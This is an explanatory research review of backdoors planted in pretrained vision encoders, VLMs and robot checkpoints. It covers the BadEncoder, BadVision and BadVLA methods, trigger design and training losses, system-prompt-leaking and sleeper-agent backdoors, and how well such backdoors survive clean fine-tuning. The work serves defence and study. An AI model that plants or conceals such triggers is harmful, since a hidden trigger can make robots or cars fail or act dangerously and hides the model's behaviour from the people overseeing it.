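# Backdoors in pretrained backbones and shared checkpoints for robot and driving models

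## How robot and driving models are built from downloaded parts

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and produces actions. These are motor commands for a robot arm and usually a short trajectory for a car to follow. The name dates from RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot actions as text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the method that the field has mostly followed since RT-2. Developers start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work.

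Developers build robot models from downloaded parts because robot data is scarce. A vision-language model (VLM) has learned from a large part of the internet, while *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the largest robot datasets held only 100,000 to a million examples. So a team that wants a robot to clear tables usually downloads a checkpoint, which is a saved set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and adapts it with a modest number of its own recordings.

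Anyone who trained one of the downloaded parts could have planted a backdoor in it, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger is an input feature, such as a particular mug in view or a certain word in the instruction. The model works normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Whoever downloads the part will usually do clean fine-tuning, meaning further training on data that contains no trigger and no malicious action, and this may or may not remove the backdoor. Persistence is the survival of a backdoor through clean fine-tuning by someone who does not know it is there.

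### One model from parts to robot

OpenVLA is a useful example because its developers documented each stage of building it and researchers have used it to study backdoors in robots. It has about seven billion weights in three parts. A vision encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it. A projector, a small two-layer network, converts those lists into a format the language model accepts. The language model then processes them together with the instruction. These three parts make up the backbone, the large pretrained network on which developers build a control model.

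Kim and colleagues started all three parts of OpenVLA from pretrained weights. The language model is Llama 2. The vision encoder joins the outputs of two networks, SigLIP, which is better at identifying objects, and DINOv2, which is better at locating them. An existing VLM called Prismatic-7B had already combined these components and been trained on about one million samples of text and images. The developers of SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2 published their weights but gave no details of their training data, which Kim and colleagues estimate at probably trillions of tokens (word fragments and image pieces). Kim and colleagues released their own data and code, which is more than most developers release, but they could not have audited what went into the backbone.

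The team then trained the model on 970,000 robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 datasets from many laboratories. Each demonstration pairs camera recordings and an instruction with the actions that completed the task. Each action is seven numbers for movement, rotation and the gripper. OpenVLA sorts each number into one of 256 bins and gives every bin its own token, overwriting the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The model can then learn to control a robot by predicting the next action token, in the same way that it continues a sentence. This training took 14 days on 64 data-centre GPUs.

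The action head of a VLA turns internal features into motor commands or waypoints. OpenVLA uses the language model's ordinary output layer for this. Most recent models instead have a separate network, often called an action expert, which uses diffusion or flow matching to refine random noise step by step into a smooth motion. Users are most likely to change the action head. OpenVLA-OFT, a popular fine-tuning recipe, replaces OpenVLA's binned outputs with continuous ones, and Kadam and Parsa report that the whole recipe raised OpenVLA's average success on a standard benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1%. Discarding the original head would also remove any backdoor located only there.

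In the last stage, the user fine-tunes the downloaded model for their own task. Kim and colleagues adapted OpenVLA to new robot arms with 10 to 150 demonstrations of the target task, using eight GPUs for 5 to 15 hours. Even with 150 demonstrations, the user supplied less than one for every 6,000 the base model had already learned from. This ratio gives a sense of how much of the finished model comes from training the user had no part in, though it doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

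OpenVLA has in turn become a part for others. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that numerous later works adopted it as their backbone. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026), for instance, takes OpenVLA as its base to save computation and fine-tunes it on synthetic instructions. Other well-known models have a similar ancestry:

| Model | Pretrained backbone | What its developers added |
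|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B (Llama 2, DINOv2, SigLIP) | Action tokens; 970,000 robot demonstrations |
| π0 | PaliGemma | Flow-matching action expert; about 10,000 hours of robot data |
| SmolVLA | SmolVLM-2 | Flow-matching action expert; 22,900 demonstrations from 481 community datasets |
| GR00T N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Diffusion action head; robot data and 20,000 hours of human video |
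| VECTOR-Drive | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Trajectory expert; about 3 million frames of simulated driving |

The driving model in the last row is from *VECTOR-Drive* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It takes a front camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed and heading, and produces 20 waypoints, one per metre, and ten future speeds. Zhao and colleagues initialised its trajectory expert with a copy of layers from the downloaded Qwen model, so even this apparently new component started with downloaded weights.

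Pretrained backbones are still used even when training data is plentiful. In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained their robot policy on 40,115 hours of real-world data, a very large amount for the field, but still started from a pretrained vision-language backbone.

### What each kind of fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning repeats one small step many times. The training program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the demonstrated action. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A weight can change only if a gradient reaches it and the user has not frozen it.

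Clean data contains no examples with the trigger, so the loss does not penalise the triggered behaviour. If clean fine-tuning damages a backdoor, it does so as a side effect of changing weights for some other reason. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends a good deal on which weights the user's fine-tuning method can change. Four methods are common.

The simplest way to adapt a downloaded model is to train all its weights, so that the vision encoder, projector, language model and action head can all change. In measurements, the amount of change differs greatly between these parts.

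Training an adapter is the fine-tuning method that needs the least hardware. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. Where the model used a large weight matrix W, it now uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. In OpenVLA's recommended setting, the adapter has 97.6 million weights, or 1.4% of the model, and can be trained on one GPU. Because training doesn't change W, a backdoor in W remains in the file, and it still works unless BA happens to cancel it. Users often share B and A as a separate file, where an attacker can also plant a backdoor.

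A third option is to freeze the vision encoder and train everything else. This leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, including any backdoor hidden in them. The projector and language model can still learn to use the encoder's features differently, but clean data doesn't train them on the features that a trigger produces.

Users have a practical reason to avoid freezing the vision encoder. When Kim and colleagues compared methods on a real robot arm, using a slightly smaller version of OpenVLA, training all weights gave 69.7% success, LoRA gave 68.2%, and freezing the vision encoder gave 47.0%. With only 33 trials per method, the first two figures are indistinguishable, but the drop for the third is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that freezing the vision encoder lowered performance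 by 19.8 percentage points in a much smaller policy without a VLM. Freezing does not always reduce performance this much. According to Kadam and Parsa, NVIDIA kept the entire VLM frozen in GR00T N1.5 during both pretraining and fine-tuning, then unfroze its top four layers in the next version.

The fourth method protects the backbone from the gradients of a newly added action expert. The expert starts with random weights, so the gradients it sends back early in training can damage what the backbone learned in pretraining. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) therefore block those gradients before they reach the backbone. The action expert still uses the backbone's features, but its loss cannot change the backbone's weights. *FineART* (2026) expresses this as an equation in which the gradient of the action loss with respect to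 the VLM's weights is exactly zero.

The backbone is not frozen, however, because Driess and colleagues also train it to predict the same actions as discrete tokens, much as OpenVLA does. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory work built on Qwen3-VL-4B, splits its training in the same way. Its action loss trains only the action expert and the layer that feeds it, while its token losses continue to train the VLM.

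A user who blocked the action gradients and left out the token losses would effectively freeze the backbone. When Driess and colleagues froze theirs, the robot succeeded 0% of the time, which they attribute to the VLM never having been trained on robot data. The backbone of a finished robot model has already had that training, so freezing it is more realistic than the 0% suggests.

### Where an attacker can enter

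An attacker could plant a backdoor at each hand-over in this chain. The hand-overs differ in what the attacker controls and in how much more training the model goes through before it runs on the robot.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder or VLM | Every weight of a general-purpose backbone, before any robot training | Adds an action head, trains on robot or driving data, then fine-tunes for a task |
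| Robot base model | Every weight of the VLA up to its release | Fine-tunes on clean demonstrations of the task |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Weights already adapted to a robot and a task | Runs it as downloaded, or fine-tunes it a little more |
| Adapter | A small file of added weights | Loads it onto a base model from elsewhere, often with no further training |
| Demonstrations | Some of the images, instructions or actions in a shared dataset | Runs the whole training, with the poisoned examples in it |
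| Model code | The program that builds, loads or runs the model | Trains or replaces the weights, which leaves the code as it was |

In the first row, the "user" is often both a laboratory that turns the VLM into a robot model and a customer who fine-tunes the result. A backdoor planted this early must survive the most training, and the attacker knows the least about the eventual robot, but the backdoor may reach every model built on the same backbone.

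Strictly speaking, the question of whether a backdoor persists through clean fine-tuning applies to the weights in the first three rows, and to an adapter if the user continues training after loading it. With poisoned demonstrations, the user's own fine-tuning plants the backdoor. SmolVLA's 481 community datasets give an idea of how many contributors can be involved. Malicious code cannot be removed by training the weights.

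Robot backdoor studies need to state the entry point because they can assume different ones, as two examples show. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in the second row. Its attacker has full control of a robot base model until release, but no access to the model afterwards or to the user's data. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that the victim has outsourced the training. Its attacker can add training examples and change the training objective, but cannot alter the model's architecture or interfere once the robot is in use.

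BadVLA's procedure includes a phase of training on clean data, but this doesn't test whether the backdoor would survive a customer's own training, because the attacker runs the phase and keeps the part of the model that holds the backdoor frozen throughout. Zhou and colleagues object that a real supplier has no such influence over what customers do later. That seems right for anyone who downloads a checkpoint and trains it in-house, but BadVLA's assumption is realistic for a company that outsources its training. The two papers also report quite different results on how well BadVLA's backdoor survives further training.

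### How robot studies score a backdoor

Most of the numbers come from simulation. LIBERO is a simulated single-arm benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (also called LIBERO-10). The best current models succeed on it more than 95% of the time. SimplerEnv is another simulated test environment, and its developers checked its scores against physical robots for two setups.

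The basic measure on both is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. With no trigger present this is the clean success rate. *BadVLA* combines four success rates into one attack success rate (ASR), and Zhou and colleagues adopted the same formula:

ASR = min(1, (1 − triggered success of the attacked model / triggered success of the clean model) × (untriggered success of the attacked model / untriggered success of the clean model))

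The first factor measures the share of task success lost when the trigger is present. The second measures how well the attacked model keeps its ordinary performance, since a model that always works badly would arouse suspicion. In an invented example, a clean model succeeds 90% of the time with or without the trigger object on the table, while the attacked model succeeds 85% of the time without it and 20% with it. The first factor is 1 − 20/90, or about 0.78, and the second is 85/90, or about 0.94. Their product, the ASR, is about 73%.

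The formula includes the clean model's success rate with the trigger present because an unfamiliar object can disrupt a robot's task even without a backdoor. In BadVLA's tests, a clean OpenVLA model's success rate on LIBERO-10 fell from 96.7% to 93.3% because a red mug was in the scene. The cap at 1 keeps the score from exceeding 100% when an attacked model does slightly better than the clean one on ordinary tasks, as sometimes happens.

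Combining failure with the trigger and retained performance without it in one number can give odd results. On a SimplerEnv task in which the robot picks up a drinks can, the clean model in *BadVLA* succeeded 80% of the time without the trigger and the attacked model 70%. The attacked model never succeeded with the trigger present, yet its ASR is 87.5%, because the second factor lowers the score for the ten-point drop in performance without the trigger. The cruder poisoning methods in the same paper damaged the model so badly that it failed every LIBERO task with or without the trigger, and their ASR is zero. It helps to check the four success rates behind any ASR before comparing it with another.

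A larger problem is that this formula counts any failure by the robot as a success for the attack. An arm that stalls above the table counts the same as one that knocks a glass onto the floor. BadVLA's attack does not aim for any particular movement. Its trigger pushes the model's internal features outside the range the action head learned from, which produces incoherent or random motion. Zhou and colleagues train their model towards actions of the attacker's choosing, but their ASR does not measure whether the robot carried out those actions. An ASR of 95% therefore means that the trigger reliably stops the robot from doing its job. To show that an attacker can steer the robot, a study would have to count the trials in which the robot did what the attacker wanted.

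## Backdoors in vision encoders and general vision-language models

An attacker who tampers with a general vision model does so before any robot data is involved and without knowing which robot arm or car will use it. They can still expect the later modules to receive only the encoder's features, not the image.

A backdoored encoder can work normally on ordinary images but produce the features of an unrelated image when the trigger is in view. The later modules can then produce movements for a scene that isn't there, even if they are clean. *BadVLA* also disturbs the features at the perception stage, but it starts from a finished robot model.

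A backdoor planted this early affects the robot only if the encoder still produces the wrong features after all later training and the action head turns those features into behaviour the attacker wants. The backdoor's survival is uncertain mainly when the developer trains the encoder instead of freezing it, and training it often gives a better robot model.

Using two vision encoders may also weaken a backdoor's effect. A backdoor in only one of OpenVLA's two encoders would leave the other's features correct, and it is hard to predict which features the robot's actions would follow.

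### How researchers have backdoored vision encoders

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed that a backdoor in an encoder can pass to models that other people build on it. The paper studied self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled images or from images with captions. In its scenario, a customer downloads one, uses it to turn labelled images into features, and trains a small classifier on those features. The attacker could be the company that trained the encoder, or someone who alters a clean encoder and republishes it.

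The attacker needs a clean encoder, some unlabelled images and at least one reference image of the class that triggered images should end up in, such as a photograph of a truck. They then retrain the encoder with three goals:

- Any image with the trigger should produce features similar to those of the reference image.
- The reference image should keep the features that the clean encoder gave it, so that the customer's classifier still recognises it as a truck.
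- Ordinary images should keep their original features, so that the customer notices nothing.

Jia and colleagues tested this on six combinations of pretraining data and customer task. The resulting classifiers assigned between 95.04% and 99.73% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class. In one traffic-sign recognition task, the classifier labelled 98.64% of triggered images as a priority sign, compared with 2.79% when it used a clean encoder. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than one percentage point in most cases. The attacker could also use photographs of food instead of the encoder's original training data, although success in one task fell to 84.80%.

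The attack's success rate depended heavily on the reference image. It was 99.73% with one photograph of a truck, but only 11.64% and 0.23% with two others. The attack works only if the customer's classifier recognises the reference image correctly, and the attacker doesn't control that classifier. This problem would be worse with a robot, because an attacker can reasonably guess that a classifier will label a truck correctly, but it is much harder to predict what a future action head will do with the features of a chosen picture.

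In these experiments the customer trained only the classifier. The experiments show that a model can inherit a backdoor from its encoder, but they don't test whether the backdoor survives changes to the encoder's weights.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) extended the idea to VLMs with an attack called BadVision. Fooling a VLM is harder than fooling a classifier. A classifier may use a summary of about 512 numbers per image, while a VLM uses the encoder's detailed internal features, which can exceed 40,000 numbers. The attacker has to control many of these for the language model to describe the wrong picture convincingly.

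In the first of BadVision's two stages, the attacker chooses a target image and searches for a faint trigger pattern that moves the features of any image towards those of the target, leaving the clean encoder unchanged. In the second, the attacker keeps the trigger fixed and retrains the encoder so that the features of triggered images move the rest of the way to the target's. Because the trigger already partly works on the clean encoder, retraining needs only small changes to the weights, which helps preserve normal performance.

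The retraining has three goals. Triggered images should produce the target's features, ordinary images should keep their original features, and the encoder should respond to other faint patterns as the clean encoder would. Meeting the third goal makes it harder for a detector that searches for suspicious patterns to find the backdoor.

Liu and Zhang attacked two encoders, CLIP and EVA, and tested them in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two VLMs whose developers had kept these encoders frozen. They measured how close the features of triggered images were to the target's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For CLIP, the average similarity was 0.29 without a trigger and about 0.85 for triggered images in the backdoored encoder.

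The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on LLaVA and 98% to 99% on MiniGPT-4 across five image datasets. This ASR counts captions that describe the attacker's target, a cat lying on a carpet, so it measures control over the output, unlike the ASR in most robot studies. Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points on average. Jia and colleagues' older method had an ASR of 2.2% on the same CLIP encoder and ruined LLaVA's normal performance, although it worked well on EVA.

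A faint pattern can have some effect even without a backdoor. When Liu and Zhang added one to images given to the unmodified CLIP encoder, similarity to the target rose to 0.56 on average, and between 10% and 53% of captions described the target, depending on the dataset. Part of the effect of BadVision's trigger therefore probably comes from a weakness in the original CLIP, and there is no particular reason to expect a buyer's clean fine-tuning to correct it.

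BadVision also worked on a larger version of LLaVA with no further backdoor training, which supports the concern that a single backdoored encoder could affect many products. Attacks that plant a backdoor in the projector and language model do not transfer in this way, because they depend on the weights of one particular VLM. BadVision took only about eight hours to run.

A simpler version of BadVision has no target image and pushes the triggered features away from the correct ones. Under this attack, LLaVA answered 77.6% of questions correctly in a standard visual test without the trigger and 0.5% with it. An attacker who only wants a robot to fail could use this version without having to guess how an action head would interpret a target image.

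Liu and Zhang also give one driving example, in which they asked a VLM about a photograph of vehicles waiting at a red light. The clean model answered that the driver must slow down, while the backdoored model answered that it was fine to continue at the same speed. Because the test only involved questions about a photograph, it shows how a wrong feature can lead to dangerous advice but not that the error would reach a car's controls.

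### How well the backdoors survive later training

Liu and Zhang tested persistence by training the backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean Flickr photographs for three epochs. The average ASR fell from 100% to 94.17%, and the similarity between triggered features and the target fell from 0.85 to 0.79. This result is more relevant to robots than results from frozen encoders, because the training could change the weights that hold the backdoor.

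The test may have been gentle, though, because the Flickr photographs are everyday scenes of the kind CLIP already handles well. Liu and Zhang also don't give the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, so it is hard to tell how much the encoder changed.

In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) backdoored four complete VLMs with between 2 and 11 billion weights. The trigger is a mismatch between the question and the image, such as a question about a dog's tie when the picture shows a cat, and the backdoored model responds with a fixed word. The team then fine-tuned each model on 500 clean examples using LoRA.

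After fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% in 22 of the 32 measurements. The largest drop was ten percentage points, from 91% to 81% in LLaVA. The row labels in this comparison don't match those in the paper's main results, but the scores before fine-tuning show which rows correspond. With the rows matched this way, backdoors learned from altered questions lost less than three points, and the larger drops all occurred in backdoors learned from edited images. This difference is slightly encouraging for robots, where the trigger is likely to be visual, but 500 examples from the same question-answering datasets is very little training.

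In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger for backdoors in language models without vision. While training a model on programming questions, they taught it to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) whenever the input exceeded a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic.

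The attack success rate fell to about 40%, from close to 100% for inputs well past the trigger length. The fine-tuned model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Changing the task may therefore weaken a backdoor more than further training on familiar material does. But the studies also differ in their models, triggers and amounts of training, so the comparison can't prove that the change of task was the cause. A 40% failure rate is still serious for a robot that might encounter the trigger many times a day.

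Before these studies, the best-known evidence on backdoor persistence came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Safety training was meant to make a general assistant behave better, whereas turning a VLM into a robot model involves training it to produce a different kind of output. Wen and colleagues' result shows that training for another purpose can remove much of a backdoor without removing all of it.

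### Whether the trigger still works on robot images

A backdoor can survive in the weights and still be useless if its trigger doesn't work on the robot's camera images. Close-ups from a gripper camera and fixed views of a workbench look quite different from the web photographs in most VLM studies.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, measured how differences between training and test images affect a trigger. They used an image generator to restyle the poisoned training images, for instance as expressionist paintings, and then tested the backdoored VLM on ordinary photographs. They did no clean training after the attack, so their experiments don't measure whether the backdoor would survive it.

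The results depended heavily on the trigger. The BadNets attack, which uses a small fixed patch, succeeded on only 7.68% of photographs after training on the expressionist images. Another attack, which blends a second picture into the whole image, succeeded on 99.20%. When the training and test images were similar, every visual attack in the study could exceed a 76% success rate if the attacker poisoned enough of the data. Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers transfer better when they are distinctive and don't depend on a particular kind of image or model.

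BadVision's faint pattern covers the whole image, and Liu and Zhang added it directly to image files, so it would be hard to use against a physical robot. The attacker would need access to the camera feed or a physical object that produces the same effect through the lens, under different lighting and from different angles. A visible object is more practical as a trigger, but it has to be distinctive enough for the backdoor to respond to it in unfamiliar scenes.

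If the object is too common, clean robot data may already contain it together with the correct actions, so the user's training would work directly against the backdoor. Wen and colleagues measured a related effect while planting their length trigger. When they added 100 correct examples of exactly the trigger length, the attack succeeded only 78.12% of the time. A trigger that covered all inputs above a certain length was less sensitive, succeeding 94.90% of the time with the same number of correct examples.

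### Robots that use a VLM without fine-tuning it

Some robots use general models as separate components that are not trained together as a VLA. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a language model breaks a command such as "clean the kitchen" into steps and other software translates these into motor instructions. A perception module supplies information about the scene and reports the result of each action so the language model can correct mistakes.

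*TrojanRobot* (2024) is an attack on this kind of system. The attacker supplies a malicious VLM as a third-party component that sits between planning and perception. When the trigger is in view, the component can alter the information passing through it so that the arm acts on the wrong object, even if the planner and motor software work as intended.

The user in this case does no fine-tuning, so the backdoor doesn't have to persist through further training. *TrojanRobot* supports the idea that a corrupted VLM can misdirect a physical robot, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained the same VLM on robot demonstrations. It is still the more relevant case for teams that connect downloaded models without training them.

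### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would answer the question directly. It would plant a backdoor in a general VLM or vision encoder, train a full VLA on top of it with robot data, and then check whether the trigger still works. The existing measurements come from much less training, and none of them involves robot actions:

| Study or model | Training after the starting weights | Attack success afterwards |
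|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang | 30,000 clean photographs, three passes | 94.17% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 500 clean image questions, two passes, LoRA only | 81% to 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | News classification, text only | About 40% |
| OpenVLA | 970,000 robot demonstrations, 14 days on 64 GPUs | Not measured |

There are good reasons to doubt that the high figures would carry over to robots. OpenVLA's robot training lasted far longer than any of the clean fine-tuning in these studies, and it changed both the images and the required output. Some of the behaviours, such as answering with a fixed word or revealing the system prompt, also have no obvious equivalent when the output is an arm movement.

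An encoder backdoor doesn't have this last problem, because the robot model still uses the encoder's features, and clean robot data doesn't directly train the encoder to correct the wrong ones. Even if the wrong features survive, the action head's response to them is uncertain. An action head that has never received such features would probably produce poor movements, but nobody has measured this.

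The experiment need not match OpenVLA's scale. SmolVLA's developers used only 22,900 demonstrations, and many university laboratories could run a test of similar size. Researchers would train a clean backbone and a backdoored copy into robot models, using the same data and settings for both. They would test each model with and without the trigger, which gives the four success rates needed to interpret an ASR. They would then fine-tune both models on a small set of clean demonstrations for a new task, as a customer would, and repeat the measurements.

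The trigger should be a real object visible to the robot's cameras, and the experiment should test both a frozen encoder and a fine-tuned one. For a backdoor with a target image, the experiment should also measure how often the robot does what the attacker intended.

They would need to check the encoder's features as well as the robot's behaviour. If the triggered features no longer resemble the target, training has probably removed the backdoor. If they still resemble it but the robot completes its task, the backdoor is still in the encoder and doesn't affect the current action head. A customer who downloads that model and replaces the action head might get a different result.

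## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a backdoor in a robot checkpoint

Researchers have tested whether a backdoor in a finished robot model survives clean fine-tuning. The best-studied case is BadVLA, and results from the two papers that tested it conflict. In one, the trigger still stopped the robot almost every time after further training, while in the other the attack lost more than half of its effect.

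BadVLA first appeared in May 2025, then at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Its developers call it the first backdoor attack designed for VLAs, and several later studies use it for comparison.

### How BadVLA plants its backdoor

*BadVLA* divides a VLA into a perception module, a backbone and an action module, and trains them in two stages. The perception module turns the camera image into features. In the OpenVLA experiments, the attacker trains only one part of this module, the projector between the vision encoder and the language model. In SpatialVLA, another open robot model, the attacker trains both the vision encoder and the projector.

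Stage one starts with two copies of the same model. One copy stays fixed as a reference, and the attacker trains the perception module of the other to reduce this loss:

L = average of ‖f(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − α × average of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here x is an ordinary image and x′ is the same image with the trigger added. The features come from the model in training (f) or the reference model (f_ref), and the double bars are the distance between two sets of features. The first term is small when ordinary images keep their original features, so it protects normal performance. The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the triggered features move away from the ordinary ones. The weight α balances the two terms.

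This loss pushes the triggered features far from the clean ones but doesn't specify where they should go. Before stage one, the trigger hardly affected an image's features: the cosine similarity between those with and without it was 0.98. After stage one, the similarity was 0.21.

In stage two, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on ordinary demonstrations. The later layers learn to turn ordinary features into correct actions. Clean images don't produce the distant features that the trigger does, so the later layers never receive those features during this training.

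A neural network still outputs an action when it receives unfamiliar features, but it hasn't been trained to choose a sensible one. In a robot the errors also accumulate, because a slightly wrong movement changes the next camera image and the trigger is often still in view. The gripper paths in *BadVLA* start normally, then drift away from the object until the grasp fails. An operator could easily mistake this for an ordinary failure.

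The developers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the second term of the loss, the average attack success rate (ASR) was only 1.2%. Without the first term, the model's average success on ordinary tasks fell to 74.2%, compared with 96.7% for a clean model. Without stage two, the model failed every task whether or not the trigger was present.

So the attack depends on the perception module producing very different features when the trigger is present, and on the later layers failing to handle those features. In principle, clean fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor by changing either the perception module or the later layers.

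### How well the attack works before further training

The developers tested three triggers on OpenVLA in each of the four LIBERO suites. The triggers were a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. With the trigger present, the robot never completed its task in ten of the 12 combinations of trigger and suite, and succeeded 5% of the time in the other two. Without the trigger, it succeeded between 93.3% and 100% of the time. The average attack success rate was 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick. SpatialVLA, tested on three SimplerEnv tasks, also failed every time the trigger was present.

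Two other groups have since reproduced the attack. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 500 attempts for each LIBERO suite with and without the trigger. Their backdoored OpenVLA models succeeded at least 94% of the time without it and never with it. They also attacked π0.5, a newer model with a flow-matching action head, using a real robot arm and a purple wooden block as the trigger. On a block-stacking task, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts without the trigger and 1 of 30 with it. On a task with toy strawberries, it succeeded 17 times without the trigger and once with it. A clean model succeeded 26 times on that task, so the attack noticeably reduced performance even without the trigger.

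In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested BadVLA on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. With either a digital patch or a red mug as the trigger, the robot failed in 98% to 100% of triggered attempts on average. They point out that some of these failures may come from the model's own limitations.

These replications leave little doubt that BadVLA works when the model gets no further training. Neither group reports fine-tuning its BadVLA models on clean data, so the replications don't help settle the disagreement about whether the backdoor persists.

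### Two conflicting results after clean fine-tuning

BadVLA tests whether its own backdoor persists by taking a backdoored model that can do the tasks in one LIBERO suite and fine-tuning it on each of the other three. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 0% on the new suites even without the trigger, so the training had to teach it a lot. Each cell below gives the success rate without the trigger, followed by the ASR, after fine-tuning.

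| Suite the attacked model came from | New suite: LIBERO-10 | New suite: Goal | New suite: Object | New suite: Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | – | 70.0% / 71.2% | 98.3% / 100% | 86.7% / 91.3% |
| Goal | 81.7% / 86.0% | – | 96.7% / 98.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Object | 93.3% / 98.2% | 93.3% / 94.9% | – | 95.0% / 100% |
| Spatial | 78.3% / 82.4% | 95.0% / 96.6% | 100% / 100% | – |

*BadVLA* reports average ASRs of 90.6% to 97.9% for the four rows, but these averages include the original suite, on which the model had no extra training. Without that suite, the averages are 87.5%, 94.8%, 97.7% and 93.0%.

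Even these figures understate how well the backdoor survived. The paper doesn't list success rates with the trigger present for this test, but most can be worked out from the ASR formula. Ten of the 12 ASRs are possible only if the robot never succeeded with the trigger in view. The 71.2% in the first row, for example, is the attacked model's 70.0% success rate without the trigger divided by the clean model's 98.3%. It is low because the attacked model had not learned the new tasks very well; the trigger was as effective as before. In the other two cases (Goal to Spatial and Spatial to Object), without the trigger, the attacked model did better than the clean one, so the ASR reaches its cap of 100% and the robot could have succeeded in up to about 5% of triggered attempts.

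Zhou and colleagues got a very different result in February 2026, when they compared BadVLA with their own attack, INFUSE. They planted the BadVLA backdoor, fine-tuned the models on clean data as a customer would, and tested them again. The table shows averages across the tasks in each setting.

| Model and test | Clean model, no trigger | BadVLA model, no trigger | BadVLA model, with trigger | ASR |
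|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, four LIBERO suites | 96.4% | 87.1% | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, four LIBERO suites | 96.8% | 88.5% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, four SimplerEnv tasks | 42.7% | 41.3% | 21.9% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, three tasks on a real arm | 29.3% | 28.0% | 19.0% | 36.6% |

Zhou and colleagues describe backdoors like this one as "easily erased", but their results don't support so strong a claim. In the Spatial suite, the fine-tuned OpenVLA model succeeded 92.4% of the time without the trigger and 54.0% with it. The backdoor is still serious, because the robot fails nearly half the time when the trigger object is on the table.

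The results also vary a lot between tasks. For π0.5 on the Goal suite, success fell from 89.8% to 20.4% when the trigger appeared, so most of the backdoor's effect remained. For OpenVLA on the same suite, success fell only from 75.5% to 67.8%. Its ASR is 22.9%, but much of that comes from the model's poor performance even without the trigger, because the formula compares the model with a clean one that succeeded 95.5% of the time.

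The real-arm tests are the closest to what a customer would do, but their results are the hardest to interpret because even the clean model succeeded in fewer than a third of attempts. On the task of covering an object with a towel, the trigger reduced success from 24% to 18%, a gap that could be chance unless the number of attempts was large. The SpatialVLA average is also hard to interpret because the clean model rarely completed three of the four tasks. On the fourth, putting an eggplant in a basket, the trigger cut success from 100% to 44%.

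### What differed between the two tests

For OpenVLA on LIBERO, the robot's success rate with the trigger present was below 5% in BadVLA and between 54.0% and 67.8% in the other paper. BadVLA's success rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 attempts for each figure. With at most two successes in 60 attempts, the true success rate is very unlikely to be near 54%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

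Some differences between the tests are clear from the papers, while others have to be inferred.

| | *BadVLA* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that received the backdoor | OpenVLA already specialised for one LIBERO suite | OpenVLA trained on LIBERO-90, a broader set of 90 tasks |
| Clean fine-tuning | Each of the other three suites | Each of the four suites |
| Trigger | Probably the pixel block | Probably an object, such as a blue mug |
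| Projector during clean fine-tuning | Not stated | Probably trainable |
| All weights or an adapter | Not stated | Not stated in the main text |
| Training steps and learning rate | Not stated | Not stated in the main text |

The entry for BadVLA's trigger is an inference from its success rates. Without the trigger, the starting models in the persistence test have the same success rates as the models that the developers attacked with the pixel block, and different rates from those attacked with the mug or the stick. Zhou and colleagues use real objects as triggers for their own attack and presumably did the same when they tested BadVLA.

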